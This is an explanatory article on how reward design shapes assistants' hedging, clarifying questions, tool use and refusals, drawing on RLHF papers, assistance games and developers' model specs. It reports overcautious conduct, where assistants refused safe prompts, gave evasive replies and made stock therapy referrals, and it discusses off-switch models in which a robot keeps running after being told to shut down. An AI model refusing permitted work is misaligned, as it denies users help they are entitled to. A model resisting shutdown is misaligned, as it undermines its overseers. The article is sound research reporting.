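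Real tools make mistakes. If searching leads to a right answer with probability *t*, the condition becomes (*t* − *p*)(1 + λ) > *k*. At *t* = 0.95, *p* = 0.9 and λ = 3, the gain is 0.2, which equals *k*, so searching has no net benefit. If the tool is less reliable than the model's memory, a higher penalty λ gives the model more reason to avoid it.

The amount deducted from the reward for each tool call, *k*, matters as much as the penalty for a wrong answer. If *k* is zero and the tool is perfect, searching is the best choice whenever *p*, the model's chance of being right without the tool, is below 1. The model then has a reason to look up even the capital of France. Excessive searching can therefore result from leaving *k* out of the reward, and some experiments on search training add it back.

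### Copying someone else's questions

Imitation can teach a model how to ask questions and call a calculator, but the model also learns to do so as often as the demonstrator did. Schulman made a similar point about saying "I don't know". The AI researcher Leo Gao has applied the reasoning to asking questions and using tools, where how often a model should do either depends on what it knows and can do.

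Suppose a demonstrator already knows that the event is a wedding, from an earlier talk with the user, and gives advice without asking. The model sees only the written request. If it imitates perfectly, it asks as seldom as the demonstrator did and has to fill in the missing fact. Gao expresses this with a formula. For hidden information *h* and behaviour *x*,

P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) · P(*h*), summed over the possible values of *h*.

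Producing *x* with this probability is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* at random from the model's prior beliefs and then acting as if that value had been observed. The model in effect guesses "wedding" or "barbecue" and gives its advice as confidently as if it had been told. Gao regards this as the more dangerous error because nothing in the output reveals the guess.

The opposite error occurs when the model has more information than the demonstrator. It asks for information it doesn't need and ignores what it learns, because it is copying the decisions of someone less informed. One model can make both errors on different subjects.

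Gao's calculator example shows that copying a demonstrator can lead a model to use tools badly when their abilities differ, even if they have the same information. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and each calculator call deducts 0.2. A demonstrator who gets 99% of sums right unaided shouldn't use the calculator, because it would add only 0.01 points per sum before the deduction. For a model that gets 70% right, the calculator adds 0.3 points, so the call is worthwhile. If the model copies the demonstrator and works unaided, it loses an average of 0.1 points per sum. A model that copies a demonstrator who is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too often.

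In principle, developers could put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but Gao considers this impractical because people rely on so much that they never state, and nothing warns developers when they leave something out. Developers could instead fit the examples to the gaps in the model's knowledge, as they can when training it to say "I don't know", but they would have to find those gaps first.

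In theory, a reward corrects these errors, because a model that asks or calculates too often or too rarely scores less. Gao warns that a reward also encourages the model to exploit its flaws. The KL penalty limits this exploitation, but it penalizes a useful change in how often the model asks as much as a harmful change of the same size. Gao hoped for a penalty that would be small for useful changes and large for harmful ones, and doubted that adjusting β would be enough.

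### Scoring one reply instead of the conversation

A reward can also make a model ask questions at the wrong rate, as the 0.3 in the first table showed. Herlihy and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this had happened to chatbots. They distinguish five strategies for an underspecified request: refuse, respond directly, hedge by covering many cases, clarify with up to three questions, or interrogate with more than three. Interrogation can reveal the most about what the user wants, but they judge that no sensible user would tolerate it.

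They compare two objectives. A good chatbot should maximise the average of *U*(θ, *C*), where θ is the user's goal, *C* is the whole conversation and *U* is its usefulness to real users. RLHF as commonly practised maximises the average of *U*(θ, *q*, *a*), where *q* is the request, *a* is a single reply and annotators judge the usefulness. Judging a single reply misses the benefit of a clarifying question, which comes a turn later. Annotators also cannot reliably tell what a stranger wanted, and they may prefer longer replies than users do. Both problems favour direct answers and hedges over questions. Some later experiments avoid the first by collecting preferences after the user has replied.

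Herlihy and colleagues sampled 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4 classify them. GPT-4 labelled more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that they were difficult to answer well without facts the user had left out. One of these asked for places to park near 72nd Street, and another asked why a friend barely talks to the user any more.

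The 23% figure is a rough estimate. The researchers tested the classifier on artificial requests with details removed, and it labelled 62% of them correctly. It recognised only 14% of the severely underspecified requests, and when it applied that label it was right 58% of the time. The artificial requests concerned films, gifts and plants, so the error rates may differ on OpenAssistant, but the true share there could be well above or below 23%.

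GPT-4 hedged and asked clarifying questions more often as requests became less detailed, but direct answers remained by far its most common response, even when requests were severely underspecified. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and neither its behavior nor the OpenAssistant sample is representative of assistants in late 2026.

The paper's test of film recommendations is more relevant today, because it measures how much worse the recommendations are when the model doesn't ask questions. A simulated user had up to four requirements (genre, release date, audience and length) and revealed only some of them. The researchers scored each reply by the share of requirements its recommended films met. Asking for clarification scored zero on the first turn because it recommended no films, but it did much better on the second, especially when the request had left out most of the requirements.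 It also gave the user less to read on average than the other strategies.

Hedging did worse than answering directly in this test but better in the outfit example, because the two were scored differently. The outfit example assumes that the user picks out the relevant advice and ignores the rest. Herlihy and colleagues averaged over every recommended film, so each irrelevant one lowered the score. On that measure, advice for both a wedding and a barbecue would score 0.5, less than the 0.6 for the plain answer. Whether a reward encourages hedging therefore depends partly on whether it penalizes irrelevant parts of an answer.

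Instructing GPT-4 to "ask yourself whether you have sufficient information" changed little, but explicitly instructing it to ask about important missing factors produced many more questions and better recommendations. The model was therefore able to ask but tended not to by default, as the single-turn explanation predicts. This does not prove the explanation, because the researchers call the finished GPT-4 "the RLHF policy" without comparing it to a version from before RLHF, and supervised fine-tuning could have caused the same habit. Their simulated user also answered every question truthfully, while real users might leave instead of answering.

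### Uncertainty about the goal itself

In the outfit example, one reply from the user resolves the uncertainty. When a user's goals are harder to state, an assistant may remain unsure how good an action is by the user's standards. Researchers study this case with assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and an assistant share a reward function, but at first only the human knows it. The assistant has to infer it from what the human says and does, and its success is measured by the true reward rather than by a rating.

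*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this type to find out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, which gives the human a utility of *U*. It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait while the human allows it or presses the switch. A rational human allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting earns the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the better of the other two options.

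For example, suppose the robot believes *U* is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting earns 0.2 on average and switching off earns 0. Waiting earns 0.6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The gain of 0.4 over acting comes from the robot's uncertainty. If it knew *U*, waiting would gain nothing. "The Off-Switch Game" compares this result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether *U* is positive.

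People also make mistakes. Suppose the human chooses correctly with probability *r*, and the robot believes with probability *p*, above one half, that the action is good. With stakes of +1 and −1,

- acting earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1;
- waiting earns *pr* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) = *p* + *r* − 1.

Waiting is better exactly when the human's judgment is more reliable than the robot's (*r* > *p*). If the human is right 75% of the time, a robot that is 60% sure should defer and one that is 95% sure should not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off in a subtler model, where people err mostly when little is at stake. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

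If deferring also carries a penalty *k*, the condition becomes *r* − *p* > *k*. Sending a user with chest pain to a doctor easily meets this condition, because the doctor can examine them and an error could be fatal. For a paper cut, the doctor's advantage is too small to justify the trip.

More uncertainty gives a robot more reason to defer, but too much makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, more steeply when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a tradeoff in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to a fallible human, while one that is too uncertain is inefficient. An assistant that hands every decision back to the user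 is inefficient in the same way.

### How RLHF differs

RLHF has a different structure. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) says that the standard method treats the reward model's score as a single known number, and that an ordinary reward model gives no measure of its own uncertainty.

Replacing a single reward number with a range of possible rewards would not be enough to make questions worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent which cannot learn more about its reward behaves the same whether it has a distribution of possible rewards or only their average. According to an essay on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, an assistant values information properly only if its plans take into account future observations as well as past data. In standard RLHF, a reply receives its final score before the user responds,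 so nothing the user says can improve that score.

One proposed fix is to lower the reward when the reward estimate is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues show that if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). This discourages replies that might exploit the reward model's errors. It makes an assistant more cautious but no more inquisitive, because it gives no extra reward for finding out what the user wants.

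Rohin Shah and colleagues argued more broadly for assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Their main point is that in an assistance game, one policy both learns the reward and acts on it, whereas RLHF separates the two. An assistant can then act on what it already knows, ask about the rest when the answer matters, and revise its plan.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that training models to produce highly rated single replies discourages both clarifying questions and hedges. Herlihy and colleagues agree about questions but expect more hedging. The first table shows how either could be right about hedging. Its scoring penalizes the question and rewards the hedge, but a rater who disliked long lists could give the hedge a low score instead.

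Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games on building houses in a version of Minecraft, where the assistant wasn't told which of more than 10^400 possible structures the human had in mind. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to build little or nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points, and doing nothing avoided that penalty.

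Their own algorithm learns to predict the human's goal separately and plans with those predictions. With a simulated human, it built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from about 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, an assistant trained by imitation 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. The researchers didn't compare it with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply in Minecraft. The assistant also couldn't ask questions in words.

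They offer only a sketch for language models. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it, so the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. This is still reinforcement learning, but the reward now comes after the whole conversation and depends on a goal that the assistant must discover.

### Objections to the assistance-game result

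The result that a robot should defer depends on the rules of the game. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, changes them one at a time. The original game has a single round, so a robot loses no future opportunities by switching off. Suppose instead that there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, and the human responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other may be good, so it does better by staying on and proposing that one next. The post fixes this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "stop". It also drops the assumption that asking for feedback carries no penalty. A robot penalized for using the human's attention will sometimes act without asking. This fits the value-of-information rule, but it means the theory doesn't guarantee deference.

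Even when the human is rational, deferring may not be best if each side has private information. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user wants to delete files with code that can crash the computer if it runs on the wrong version of the operating system. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. The user's yes or no therefore reflects just one of the two relevant facts, and the paper shows that under the best joint strategy the assistant sometimes skips the question. Letting the two exchange more than a yes or no would address the problem, so the example supports asking informative questions as much as it argues against deferring.

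The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that an assistant can manage irrational users if it knows how they are irrational, and that the real danger is wrong assumptions about them. For example, an assistant that mistakes politeness for approval could become certain of the wrong goal and then have no reason to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, an AI has an incentive to leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain, so false certainty removes that incentive.

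Users may not know the reward themselves. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they like, and warns that methods that assume people choose almost optimally can fail with them. A clarifying question is less useful when the user has never tried either option, and it may be better for the assistant to suggest one and see how the user reacts.

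The main practical obstacle has been computation. The assistant must plan while tracking a belief about hidden goals, which quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible goals grows. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan concluded that such formalisms never became widely used because they were too hard to apply to large models, and that they had not been very fruitful as theory either. Developers adopted the simpler RLHF instead. Work has continued, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for repeated games of this type, in which the assistant observes only the human's actions.

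## What developers asked for and what their training produced

Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how they had trained several assistants, including some of the instructions they gave raters and the faults they later found in the assistants. In several cases, the developer had asked for behavior similar to the fault, and training produced too much of it or produced it in the wrong situations. Some of the developers' explanations are guesses, but they tested others by changing the suspected cause and training again.

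### InstructGPT and the cannonball

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately because it depended on the cannonball's weight, the pumpkin's material, the distance between them and other factors. It then listed possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. The researchers comment that the pumpkin would probably explode. They chose the question to illustrate a fault, but used the model's reply without selecting it from several attempts.

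"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, reports that the model "can overly hedge". Given a simple question, it sometimes replies that there is no single answer and offers several, even when one is fairly clear. The researchers suspect that this is partly because they told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting the limits of one's knowledge. The contractors may therefore have preferred hedged replies, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

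This explanation is a conjecture. Testing it would require collecting two sets of comparisons, one with the request for humility and one without, and training a model on each. Ouyang and colleagues did not run this experiment or measure how often the model hedged, and none of the twelve entries on the contractors' rating form covered hedging. The conjecture fits the flat bonus for hedged wording described earlier. But the model could also have learned to hedge from the example responses the contractors wrote, or raters might simply have liked answers that covered many cases.

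OpenAI also changed its instructions during the project. It had contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, then told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Under the evaluation instructions, a request for clarification is helpful when the task is too confusing, and a rambling answer is unhelpful. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than reply that the matter is "not totally clear". OpenAI therefore distinguished useful doubt from misplaced doubt, at least in its instructions to the people who judged the finished model.

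InstructGPT could also hedge and invent things in the same reply. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, then attributed several theories to unnamed experts. The researchers think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. With this instruction, the RLHF models leaned towards true but uninformative replies, and did this better than the original GPT-3.

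### How Anthropic's assistant learned to evade

Ouyang and colleagues left training models to refuse for later work, and warned that such models might over-generalise and refuse innocuous requests. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a fault of this kind in early versions of their assistant, which gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, the assistant recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all.

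The way Anthropic collected its comparisons helps explain this. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the *more harmful* reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. For the red-teaming comparisons, the reward model then learned to score the rejected reply higher. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

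A reply such as "I can't answer that" scores very well under this scheme because other replies are rarely less harmful. The assistant only has to recognise a sensitive request to earn a high score. Being helpful takes more skill, so helpfulness improved more slowly with training. On red-team prompts, the trained assistant scored near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

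Choosing the more harmful reply also made each red-team conversation worse as it went on, so the later turns gave the reward model few examples of sophisticated responses to a hostile user. The researchers wanted what they call a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. The reward model could learn what to avoid from the red-team data, but little about what to do instead.

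The KL penalty did little to restrain the assistant. Its coefficient was 0.001, so even a divergence of 100, more than these runs typically reached, would have subtracted only 0.1 points from the reward. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, but they acknowledge that traces of the behaviour remained in their published samples.

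The same project's reward models scored honest admissions of ignorance too low. In one test item, a user asks how a US presidential election works. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other gives a fluent explanation with false figures, including the claim that 250 electoral votes are enough to win. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models strongly preferred the false explanation. This was the worst of three cases in which the models confidently preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

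This may have been an unusually hard case, because people had written the misleading answer for the test and the reward models had been trained only on text from language models. But the crowdworkers made similar choices. They often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. The same data collection can therefore produce both evasive answers on sensitive topics and confident errors on factual ones, because raters could see that a refusal was harmless but not that a fluent answer was false.

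### Constitutional AI changes the comparison

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) add in *Constitutional AI* that once the older assistant received an objectionable request, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests, and say that asking the workers to pick the more harmful reply may have contributed.

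Their new method kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make the comparisons for harmlessness. It used 16 written principles and had two stages.

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered a provocative prompt. The researchers then had it criticise its own answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. They repeated this to get four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions.
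2. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt. Another model read them as the options in a multiple-choice question and picked one according to a principle. One principle asks for the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

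Such a principle gives a bare "I can't answer that" less of an advantage, because a wise and friendly person would usually explain the objection. The first stage also makes explanations common before reinforcement learning begins, so they are easier to reinforce.

Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", but give no rate. Crowdworkers who compared the models' replies also judged the new assistant more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which put the older assistant at a disadvantage because it had learned from comparisons that favoured evasion. The experiment doesn't show whether human raters given the new instructions from the start could have trained an equally open assistant.

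When training with the new reward went on too long, the assistant became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance to its replies. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory replies and by making the labels less extreme.

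A model that reasons step by step before choosing usually ends up almost certain of its choice, so the researchers softened the labels by limiting the recorded probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the formula that links reward scores to preferences, a probability of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points, while 99% corresponds to about 4.6 points. The limit therefore reduces the reward the assistant can gain by exaggerating whatever the principles favour. The evidence for these remedies comes from reading sample replies, so their effect on how often stock phrases appear is unknown.

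### Rules for where to refuse

When principles are general, what counts as harmful depends on the labelling model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) set out to specify exactly which requests OpenAI's models should refuse and in what style.

The researchers first trained a model on human safety data for comparison. Experienced annotators rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. The first model trained this way refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. They traced this to a shortage of low-rated refusals. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included one, so the data as a whole contained three times as many good examples of refusal as bad ones. Safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training set, yet the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

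The researchers then added a low-ranked refusal to every comparison for safe prompts and trained again. The second model no longer refused everything. This is much stronger evidence than the conjecture about InstructGPT, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. It also shows that a reward model can encourage refusals that the annotators' guidelines did not ask for, because its training data contained few low-ranked refusals.

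Annotators' assumptions caused a different problem in another of the team's experiments, where OpenAI wanted empathetic responses to users at risk of self-harm. Some annotators favoured replies that referred these users to a US suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries.

Rule-based rewards add a second score to that of the ordinary reward model. A language model acting as grader reads each response and estimates the probability that certain statements about it are true, such as "refuses", "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". The total reward for a response *c* to a prompt *p* is

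*R*_total(*p*, *c*) = *R*_rm(*p*, *c*) + Σ *w_i* · φ_*i*(*p*, *c*),

where *R*_rm is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ_*i* is a feature such as one of these probabilities, and each *w_i* is a weight. The researchers choose the weights so that better responses, according to the written rules, lead worse ones by at least one point.

Suppose the ordinary reward model gives 2.0 points to a good answer to a safe question and 1.9 to a refusal. The grader assigns a 95% probability that the refusal is a refusal, and 0% that the answer is one. A weight of −1 on "refuses" lowers the refusal's score to 0.95 and increases the answer's lead from 0.1 to 1.05. For requests that the model should decline, the rules rank a brief, polite refusal first.

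OpenAI researchers then judged three models' replies without knowing which model had written each one. They labeled 283 of the prompts as deserving an answer.

| Training | Safe prompts refused | Replies with disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Human safety data, corrected | 15.3% | 0% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Training with the rules removed most of the needless refusals, but the resulting model also produced some disallowed content that the human-data model had blocked. On XSTest, a public set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the human-data model refused 4.5% of the questions and the rule-trained model refused 0.5%. In the team's tests, larger graders also led to fewer needless refusals. The largest grader judged the statements correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 44% for the smallest.

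This method suits refusals because a grader can recognise a refusal from the text, and the type of request determines whether the model should refuse. It is harder to apply to hedging, because a rule that rewards or penalises every "I think" would be another flat bonus or penalty for tone. Mu and colleagues likewise expect their method to be harder to apply where good behaviour is hard to define in explicit rules.

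### From refusals to safe completions

Even with precise rules, a model still has to choose between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this choice with an example from OpenAI's o3. When a user asked in technical language for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound at a distance, o3 gave full instructions. It refused when a user asked for the same information in more suspicious-sounding words. The model had learned to judge a request by its apparent intent, but the wording gave little evidence of the user's real intent.

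OpenAI's replacement, used for GPT-5, scores the reply. One reward model measures how well the reply complies with the safety policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another measures its helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* · *s*.

A seriously unsafe reply has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A harmless reply that gives no help gets little reward. The helpfulness score *h* counts both direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safer alternative. Suppose the grader gives these scores to three possible replies to the firework question.

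| Reply | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and a referral | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The bare refusal, which did well in Anthropic's early comparisons, now receives the least reward, and guidance with a referral receives the most. GPT-5 gave guidance with a referral. It withheld the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and told the user to work under a licensed pyrotechnician. OpenAI intended this deferral, since the reward explicitly counts constructive alternatives as help.

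The same reward can still favor a cautious reply to a harmless question if the grader gets the safety score wrong. The full answer should earn 1 · 1 = 1 and beat the cautious reply's 0.6. If the grader gives the full answer a safety score of 0.5, it earns only 0.5 and the cautious reply wins. The same happens at any safety score below 0.6 for the full answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two otherwise similar models, one with the old refusal method and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' replies to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn at random from ChatGPT traffic. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%; the rest were ties. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, 56%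 to 32%, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The gains were largest where the old model had refused. According to an automated grader, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a full point on a four-point scale, while gains on benign and ambiguous prompts were small. The scale favours the new style because it gives a bare refusal 1 point and safety education 2, so the human reviewers' preferences are better evidence that the change helped people. The small gain on benign prompts suggests that rewarding alternatives did not make the model much more evasive about harmless requests. The main results do not include a rate of needless refusals, so they can't be compared directly with the 3.0% for rule-based rewards.

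### What the Model Spec and Claude's constitution ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, says that version's defaults include expressing uncertainty, asking clarifying questions when necessary, and using the right tool for the job. OpenAI therefore wanted hedges, questions and tool calls in principle by 2024, but these defaults don't establish how many it wanted or where.

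The 2024 version gave a partial answer for uncertainty by ranking five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The payoffs in the earlier hedging example follow this order, and they make hedging the best choice when the model's chance of being right is between 62.5% and about 83%. But payoffs of 1, 0.9, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 follow the same order, and they make hedging best between 10% and 50% and a plain answer best above that. The ranking rules out rewarding a hedged right answer more than a confident one, but it doesn't determine how sure a model must be before it drops the hedge.

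The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept the ranking and also asked models to weigh the possible harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question. In one of its examples of misunderstanding, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all their files, a mistake that a short question could prevent. On medical, legal and financial topics, the *Model Spec* asked for useful information with a brief disclaimer and a recommendation to see a professional where appropriate. It listed excessive hedging among the habits to avoid.

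OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the February version was meant to cover every reason for which the company wants its models to refuse. By that standard, a refusal for any other reason is a side effect. Caveats are harder to classify because many of the defaults are adjustable. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override, so a model that leaves out a disclaimer may be following a customer's instructions.

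OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a user's instructions are usually the clearest signal of what that user values. OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a situation.

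The five values don't include a ranking of answers, so the old ranking is best read as OpenAI's aim for its models of 2024 and 2025. Honesty is still relevant to how a model expresses uncertainty, and respect for human agency to when it leaves a decision to the user. But broad values make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a caveat is a side effect of training, because they must first decide what a model with good judgment would have said.

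The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also relies mainly on judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to avoid deliberate vagueness. Anthropic lists needless caveats, unrequested moralising and refusals that cite unlikely harms as faults. It wants Claude's advice to be frank, suited to the person's situation, and based on care for them instead of defensive caution.

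Two passages address older problems. Users can turn off Claude's default of suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Anthropic's 2022 assistant overused such referrals to therapy. On long tasks that Claude carries out alone, waiting for a human can waste a lot of time. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to look for ways to pose a question while continuing to work, and to consider pausing for confirmation mainly before a potentially destructive action, which fits the value-of-information rule.

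These documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what their rewards encourage. For safety policies, Yuan and colleagues describe a direct link between the two. The model is given the written policy while generating its training examples, and a reward model then scores replies against that policy. Their reward has no separate term for whether a caveat matches the model's chance of being right. A developer could also train a model to add caveats on purpose. Anthropic's researchers noted in 2022 that the constitutional method could train a model to add heavy caveats to certain kinds of advice.

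| Behaviour | Written aim | Reported result | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging by InstructGPT | Reward epistemic humility | Hedged answers to simple questions; no rate | Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded hedges; untested |
| Evasion and referrals to therapy by Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Be helpful, honest and harmless, largely as crowdworkers understood these words | Stock replies to sensitive questions; no rate | Bai and colleagues blame too much optimisation for harmlessness and the choice of the more harmful reply |
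| Explained refusals under Constitutional AI | Engage with the user and explain objections | "Virtually never evasive", but stock reassurance after too much training | Bai and colleagues credit the new comparisons and blame over-training for the stock phrases |
| Refusal of safe prompts by OpenAI's 2024 test models | Answer safe requests and refuse disallowed ones | All refused in the first run; 15.3% after correcting the data; 3.0% with rules | Mu and colleagues found too few low-ranked refusals, and retraining supported this |
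| Partial answers and referrals under safe completions | Help as much as the safety policy allows | More helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for refusal training | Yuan and colleagues credit a reward for safe alternatives; a controlled comparison supports the method as a whole |
| Caveats and questions in current assistants | Honesty and judgment (Model Spec, 2026); calibration without needless caveats (Claude's constitution) | None in either document | OpenAI says that capable models need judgment where instructions run out |

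## What human raters and reward models prefer

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their contractors had rewarded InstructGPT for hedging, but they did not measure this. Researchers have since tested how raters and reward models respond to expressions of doubt, and most direct tests found that doubt makes a response less likely to be preferred. Other results seem to contradict this. Some reward models favour vague answers, and one large set of AI-labelled comparisons favours hedged wording. Whether these results conflict depends on what each study counted as doubt and whether people or models supplied the labels.

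### Two ways to measure a preference

Researchers can compare how often hedging words appear in the responses that raters chose and in those they rejected. The counts reflect real decisions about ordinary text, but the two responses in a pair usually differ in many ways. If hedged answers are wrong more often, raters who care only about accuracy will reject them more often, and will seem to dislike hedging.

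Alternatively, researchers can add a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to an otherwise unchanged answer and measure how much the reward model's score changes. Any change must come from the phrase. However, this tests the reward model and not the people whose choices it learned from, and a reward model can exaggerate their preferences.

### Plain, emphatic and doubtful openings

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, applied both methods. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score questions about national capitals, each followed by one of 30 common openings to an answer, and averaged the scores.

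| Opening | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The answer is" | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Doubtful | "Perhaps it's" | −1.86 |

Emphasis lowered the score by about three points and doubt by almost six, so this reward model did not simply reward confidence.

Zhou and colleagues then examined four datasets used to train the reward model. Words of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones, and emphatic words in 2.72% and 2.95%. When paired responses differed in this respect, raters chose responses expressing doubt 9% less often than responses with neither doubt nor emphasis, and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not towards emphasis.

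Both methods favor plain text, but by different amounts. If "9% less often" means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, plain text leads by about 0.2 points under the Bradley–Terry formula, compared with 5.9 points from the reward model. The reward model's scores may overstate the raters' preference. The test was also unusual because the reward model scored fragments such as "Perhaps it's" as complete replies, and raters would seldom have seen replies that stopped before the answer. The order of the three scores is therefore more informative than the differences between them.

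The raters' choices may not reflect a dislike of doubt either, because accuracy alone could produce the same pattern. In another part of the study, nine models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions, mostly under instructions to give their certainty or their reasoning. Their emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and their doubtful ones 32%. Suppose a rater always recognised a right answer, had no preference about wording, and chose at random when both answers were right or both were wrong. Given one emphatic and one doubtful answer with these accuracies, the rater would choose the emphatic one 0.5 + (0.53 − 0.32)/2 = 60.5% of the time, a larger gap than the one in the datasets. The datasets contain other models and tasks, so the calculation is only an illustration.

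### Doubt on right and wrong answers

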